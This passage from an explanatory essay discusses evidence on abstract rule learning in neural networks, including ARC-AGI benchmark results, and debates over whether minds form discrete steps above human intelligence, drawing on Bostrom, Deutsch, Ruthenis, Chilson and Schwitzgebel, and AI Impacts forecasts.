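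This may be compatible with the results on theory of mind, where larger models were more reliable. Li and Webb's small network had only one thing to learn, while a language model has to learn rules along with facts, grammar and much else, and may need many more parameters to do all of these well.

In these experiments, then, varied data accounted for most of the effect. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports a related result from comparing models trained only on text with models also trained on images. Suppose a model reads a list of colours and objects and has to say which object was blue. It can remember that blue came fourth and name the fourth object, or it can look for the object linked to "blue" wherever it appears in the list. Training on images moved the model from the first method towards the second, which works better on unfamiliar lists. Large models that process images also relied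 more on matching content than comparable text-only models did. The paper calls this method symbolic, although matching a colour is simpler than reasoning about abstract roles.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity is the primary driver of symbolic computation and that the transformer's built-in features aren't necessary. Their evidence supports this well for their task, but less well for language models in general. Their networks reproduced only the first of the three mechanisms in Llama3-70B, and architecture might matter more for the other two. The plain feed-forward network also received only short sequences of the same length, so Li and Webb don't show that it could use the rule in a longer text, where the limits on what each architecture can compute become important. They also say they don't know how the mechanism works in that network.

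Whether this counts as scaling alone depends on what changes. More training sequences of the same kind and longer training both count. Adding new rules or breaking the link between tokens and roles does not, because it changes what the network learns from, even if the amount of data stays the same. For a language model, amount and variety usually increase together, because a larger collection of text tends to contain more words, subjects and patterns. A model could therefore acquire abstract rules as its training data grew, even though the cause was the added variety and not the amount.

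The experiments also weaken an objection that applies to theory of mind, that models learn an ability only by copying people who already have it. Li and Webb's networks had no human text to copy. But Li and Webb designed the data so that each sequence followed a clear rule and a network could succeed only by learning it. A young animal has to find such rules among a great deal of irrelevant experience.

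### Coloured grids and games without instructions

The ARC-AGI puzzles test abstraction on a much wider variety of rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one doesn't directly solve another.

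The second set, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format, but its rules often have several parts or depend on context. For example, a small key in the corner might show that shapes with one hole should become red and shapes with two holes blue. The solver has to realise that the key is a code, count the holes in shapes of any size or outline, and colour each shape to match the key. This task comes closer to reasoning about roles than ABA does, because shapes that belong together may look different.

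In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%, according to a table OpenAI published with the model's release. The later figure is the company's own, but even a considerably lower one would be a very large improvement. This result makes it hard to maintain that AI systems can't work out a new rule from a few examples.

But the improvement doesn't show that a larger network was enough. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the recent progress of language models to new methods of fine-tuning as well as to larger models and more data. These methods include training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. o3 already did this, so introducing the method can't explain the gain, but later models may have learned to reason this way better or for longer. Developers can also generate large numbers of similar puzzles to train models on. If Li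 and Webb are right about variety, training on many different rules is a particularly effective way to teach a network to reason abstractly.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. A good score requires doing this without wasting many moves, so the player has to remember what it has tried. An AI model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages the record of the game so far.

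The harness can change a model's score substantially. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text and other information it is processing).

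That 37-point difference can't come from size, since the model was the same both times. It most likely comes from how the system stored and retrieved information between moves, which is part of its memory and control flow. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the difference is more interesting for the dispute about minds, because it shows how much a system's abilities can depend on its organisation outside the network. It also makes a poor score harder to interpret, since someone who saw only the lower one might conclude that Astra lacked an ability it could use with a better record of its moves.

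### Did learning cross the step or build it?

Supporters of the continuous view can take the circuits as evidence that ordinary learning can cross the supposed step. Penn and colleagues had found it hard to build a network that binds items to roles, and inferred that our ancestors' minds must have gone through a fundamental change. But the networks in these studies acquired a form of binding through many small adjustments to their parameters, without a special component for it. Even a plain feed-forward network could learn it.

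Those who believe in steps can reply that the circuits confirm their account of mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematic thought requires structured symbols, and the network that succeeded turned out to contain something like them. Yang and colleagues think their results support the claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but count against the claim that it must be innate. A network that has learned only which tokens are usually A also differs in kind from one that represents the roles, because it fails when the roles are reversed, however accurate it was before. On this reading, a real step separates the two networks, and a network can cross it through training.

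The two readings agree about most of the facts but differ over which level of the system has to stay fixed, the problem that Sloman's account of architecture raised. Li and Webb's networks kept the same layers and connections while the operations they performed changed. If architecture means the operations, the networks changed architecture. But a step-class also requires a gap that a mind can't cross by growing, and some of these networks crossed it just by training longer on the same data. For simple patterns such as ABA, the evidence therefore supports a real difference in mechanism but not a step-class.

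Nobody has yet traced the mechanism for richer roles in comparable detail. A brain may also be less able than an artificial network to reorganise itself through practice, so an ape might never make a transition that a small transformer makes in hours. But we should be cautious about interpreting animal experiments. Laboratory animals may see a limited set of items over thousands of trials, and they often end up responding to appearance. Networks with similarly narrow training did much the same and kept their shortcuts, including some whose design could learn the rule.

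## Whether there are further steps above human minds, 2011 to 2026

If a step separates humans from apes, another might separate humans from a more capable mind. Nobody has such a mind to test, so the arguments rest on analogies and the theory of computation. Some writers expect many steps above us, while others think humans have already taken the last one. A third group denies that minds can be placed on a single scale.

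### A chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up the work. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, so it is the only one of the three that resembles a further step.

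According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, he explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it. Someone can lack one such capacity and otherwise think normally, so all humans may lack some talents that another mind could have.

In his 2015 essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban placed animals, humans and machines on a staircase of intelligence. He argues that a chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but could never grasp that someone built it. Similarly, he thinks we could never understand what a machine two steps above us can do, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said more cautiously that we "might not even be able to understand" what such a machine had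 done. He also noted how little human DNA differs from a chimpanzee's.

The analogy shows that a small biological difference can go with a very large difference in understanding, but it doesn't show that this can happen again above the human level. Nobody can explain a skyscraper to a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees have never learned a language in which to follow the explanation. People, however, have such a language, and they can write down what they don't yet understand and return to it later.

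In his book, Bostrom distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, for example by first creating another kind of mind. This distinction makes the upper steps look less absolute. The three forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually lead to the others. If people can build a quality superintelligence, they too can reach its results indirectly. Chimpanzees could never reach human results this way, because they can't design a human. But building a better mind doesn't improve the builders' own minds, so they might still have to take its results on trust.

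### Universality as the last step

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no further steps above human minds. His argument rests on what he called the jump to universality, in which a system improves gradually for some limited purpose until one small change allows it to do everything of a certain kind. Number systems are one of his examples. Roman numerals are more convenient than tally marks, but large enough numbers require new symbols. Ten digits whose values depend on their position are enough to write any whole number.

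Deutsch believes that humans made a similar jump in their ability to explain things. On his view, a mind that can create and criticise explanations can in principle understand anything any mind can understand. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with computers and time.

The example of numerals is convincing because we know which numbers there are and can prove that ten digits are enough to write them all. We have no comparable list of possible explanations, so we can't prove that human thought covers them all. Deutsch's claim is a reasonable conjecture, but the analogy supports it less than it seems to.

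In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) also argued that general intelligence is either present or absent. The essay is about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing-complete system can imitate every other Turing-complete system, while a system that falls just short can't.

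According to Ruthenis, people can model any mathematical object, if necessary with pen and paper. They also keep less in memory by treating many things as one, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as a strategy. This ability consists of a way to construct new abstractions and a planning process that can use any abstraction it receives. An animal has to eat a new fruit to learn what it is and whether it is good, whereas a person can hear the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out some good moves before playing.

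Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent needs this generality, because the world is larger than the agent's mind. The agent has to summarise the world, and it can't know in advance what kinds of things its summaries will have to describe. But a crow also lives in a world larger than its mind and gets by without modelling everything, so the argument applies at most to agents that have to cope with every possible environment.

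When a commenter asked what the world would be like if there were no such threshold, Ruthenis expected animals to have a much greater variety of abilities, and much of the universe to be incomprehensible to us. The commenter replied that animals and the universe were incomprehensible to us at first, and that people came to understand them through long, cumulative work. Our failure to find facts we can't understand is also weak evidence that none exist. Urban's chimpanzee takes the skyscraper for part of nature and doesn't notice that there is anything to explain, and we wouldn't notice facts that were beyond us in the same way.

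### Thoughts that no human could have

There are certainly some thoughts that humans can't have unaided. A mind with a much larger working memory might grasp a relation among 50 quantities as a single thought, but a person would have to work through it a few pieces at a time. It is harder to say whether any thought would remain out of reach even with writing, tools and unlimited time.

The theory of computation seems to exclude such thoughts, at least for any mind that a computer could imitate. Bostrom points out in a note in his book that a person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine by hand, though very slowly. With enough paper and time, a person could therefore run any such mind's program and get the same answers. A machine that could solve problems no Turing machine can would be an exception, but a commenter on Ruthenis's essay observed that a useful one would probably require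 physical laws very different from the ones we know.

In practice, a person who completed one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to complete the billion steps that a modern processor can do in about a second. If the person got 999 steps in 1,000 right, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error would be about one in 22,000. Checking every step would reduce errors but take even longer. Two minds that can compute the same things in principle may therefore differ enormously in what they compute in practice.

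A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who ran a superintelligent program by hand might write down a correct design for an engine without knowing why it works. To understand the design, the person would have to find parts of the computation that make sense by themselves and see how they fit together. Turing-completeness guarantees that people can reach the answer, but not that they can understand it. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so it needs more support than the theory of computation provides.

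An experiment could give some evidence about whether machines can have concepts that people can't learn. Suppose a machine uses a new concept to predict correctly which materials will have some useful property, then explains the concept as well as it can. People study the explanation for as long as they like, with notes and computers, and then make predictions about new materials without the machine's help. If they never improve, the explanation might be bad. A second machine, with no more speed or memory than a person, could rule this out by learning the concept from the same explanation. Even this wouldn't prove that people could never learn the concept, for the same reason that no failed test ever refuted Macphail's null hypothesis.

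We can often check a machine's result without understanding how the machine reached it. If a machine predicts how certain materials will behave and they behave that way, we have good reason to think its reasoning is more than noise, even if no one can follow it. Some critics of the idea of superintelligence are therefore wrong to say that anything a machine could never explain to us would be noise rather than intelligence.

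The same critics argue more convincingly that superintelligence would be an ordinary kind of mind with better equipment. Many of the advantages Bostrom lists for digital minds fit this description. According to *Superintelligence 5*, their components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Digital minds could also have more components and better memory. People could copy these minds, and the copies could share what they had learned.

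Other advantages on the list concern design. Developers could edit a digital mind, or give it special software for subjects that people have to reason through slowly, much as our visual system lets us recognise a face without conscious calculation. Such a mind would work by a different mechanism from ours and do things that no unaided person can do, but it wouldn't belong to a higher computational class than a person with unlimited paper and time. So whether it counts as a step above us depends on whether steps are defined by mechanism, unaided ability or computational class.

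### A threshold that gradual growth can reach

Even if universality is all-or-none, useful ability can grow gradually on both sides of the threshold. Turing-completeness, for example, requires very little. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, is Turing-complete, and nobody would call it intelligent. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out that computers passed this threshold decades ago, and that researchers have since combined them with planning programs in many ways without a corresponding jump in results. Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that the decisive part is a planning process that can use any new abstraction. This reply is consistent, but nobody has specified the process precisely enough to tell which systems have it.

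Another commenter compared general intelligence to a geometric series, in which each term is *r* times the one before. If the first term is *a* and *r* is less than 1, the terms add up to

*a*/(1 − *r*).

We might think of *a* as a mind's first idea and *r* as the average number of further ideas that each idea leads to. The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when it is 0.8 and 10*a* when it is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. A series that levels off differs in kind from one that never does, but *r* can cross that boundary by growing smoothly, and the total rises steeply well before *r* reaches 1.

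No mind has time for infinitely many ideas, which blurs the boundary further. After 100 terms, the series with *r* = 1 adds up to 100*a* and the one with *r* = 0.99 to about 63*a*. After 1,000 terms, the totals are 1,000*a* and about 100*a*. An observer would see a modest difference in amount at first, and much later would see the mind with *r* = 0.99 slow almost to a halt. This threshold effect doesn't require a gap that growth can't cross.

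Ruthenis accepts that an AI system might have a general reasoning process but use it rarely or badly at first, just as humans with brains of modern size lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. This is still a theory of steps because Ruthenis also claims that today's language models lack the process entirely and that scaling won't supply it.

Ruthenis illustrates the claim with a nonsense word. If a prompt defines "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a language model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. On this account, the model has learned a template with slots for a name and a value, which it fills in. It has a vast number of such templates, some very abstract, but only training can create new ones. Ruthenis concluded in 2023 that language models had no fluid intelligence, meaning the ability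 to work out new methods for new problems.

That conclusion is harder to defend now that the best reported scores on ARC-AGI-2 are so high, since each puzzle has its own rule. Ruthenis had anticipated this reply and argued that a new game might resemble games the model already knew. The only definitive test Ruthenis suggests is to have a model invent a new field of science, which most people couldn't do either. If success on every easier test can be attributed to templates, the theory is almost impossible to refute before a system far surpasses people. Ruthenis points out that the opposite view has a similar weakness, because its supporters can always say that a model ten times larger will succeed.

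### Minds that fit on no single scale

Urban's staircase and the idea of a last step at the human level both suggest that minds can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no natural way to count or weight them.

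Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any single measure of general intelligence, someone could always construct an equally plausible one with a very different result. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in handling objects, while a person scores 60 and 90. The machine wins by 81 to 68 if mathematics counts three times as much as handling objects, but the person wins by 83 to 54 if the weights are reversed, and neither weighting is the correct one.

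Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence familiar, and intelligence with an unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses strange. An image classifier might identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People find this ridiculous, but human optical illusions might look just as ridiculous to a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly depending on the harness, which also shows that a single score may reveal little.

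Hodos and Campbell made much the same objection to ranking animals. It is a strong objection to the staircase, but it doesn't rule out steps. A mind that can do everything another can, and more, ranks higher whatever the weights. In the example above, a machine that scored 95 on both would rank above the person under every weighting. Deutsch and Ruthenis don't need a single scale either, because they claim only that some minds can eventually learn anything and others can't.

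Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will surpass people at virtually everything. They expect humans to keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. This is their least secure claim, because a difference in architecture makes it likely that two systems will have different weaknesses but doesn't prevent one from outperforming the other at every task people care about.

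### From the human-chimpanzee gap to forecasts of AI

Some forecasts of AI also draw on the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some respects, although their lineages separated recently in evolutionary terms. If a small change in brains made so much difference, a small improvement in AI might too. On this reasoning, a system somewhat below human level could soon be followed by one far above it.

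*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines this argument and similar ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A jump in computer chess in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five such jumps.

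In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an influential reply to the argument from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they may be far worse at these than a brain like theirs could be. Fairly simple changes could then produce an enormous improvement. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system more useful, so they should find the simple improvements early, and each new best system should be only slightly better than the last.

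AI Impacts argues that if someone had selected for human-like success from the start, it should have been possible to produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The large gap we observe between humans and chimpanzees would then come from what evolution selected for, not from a threshold in brain size. Nobody can run this experiment on apes. Small language models can do some of what large ones do, which is roughly what we would expect if AI Impacts is right, though these models learned from text that humans had already written.

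Like supporters of the cultural explanation, AI Impacts also suggests that part of the gap may come from people sharing discoveries through language rather than from individual minds. The group says the argument would be stronger if individual humans were radically better than apes on particular measures of ability, and if evolution had been selecting for those abilities. Experiments such as the oddity task give some support to the first condition, but nobody knows whether evolution selected for the abilities behind the results.

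Christiano's reply depends on developers training systems for the abilities that matter, which they don't always do. A model trained only to predict text gets no direct reward for carrying out a long plan, so that ability might be as neglected as a chimpanzee's ability to do science. Ruthenis expects a jump for this reason. Developers have already given language models enormous amounts of knowledge and computing power, so if they discovered how to add general reasoning, the first system with it might almost immediately be far more capable than a person. Safety methods that had worked on earlier systems might then fail, with little time to correct them.

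Progress could be abrupt in this way, but only if a single missing component exists and partial versions of it are of little use. Both premises are uncertain. The second is doubtful because developers now reward models for completing many kinds of long tasks, and would probably notice a partial success and build on it. The steady rise of the Epoch index is evidence against such a jump having happened by late 2026, although Ruthenis expected one only after a change in design.

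If there is no single scale of intelligence, forecasters have to predict each ability separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the accelerating curve often used to depict an "intelligence explosion" requires a quantity of intelligence on its vertical axis. AI Impacts gives an example of how uneven abilities could matter. Self-driving cars may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time their weakest skill is good enough for them to be used safely everywhere. If developers replaced human drivers all at once, bicycle safety would improve suddenly even though every skill had improved gradually. But companies can usually introduce a technology in stages and let people do what it still does badly, which would spread the improvement over many years.
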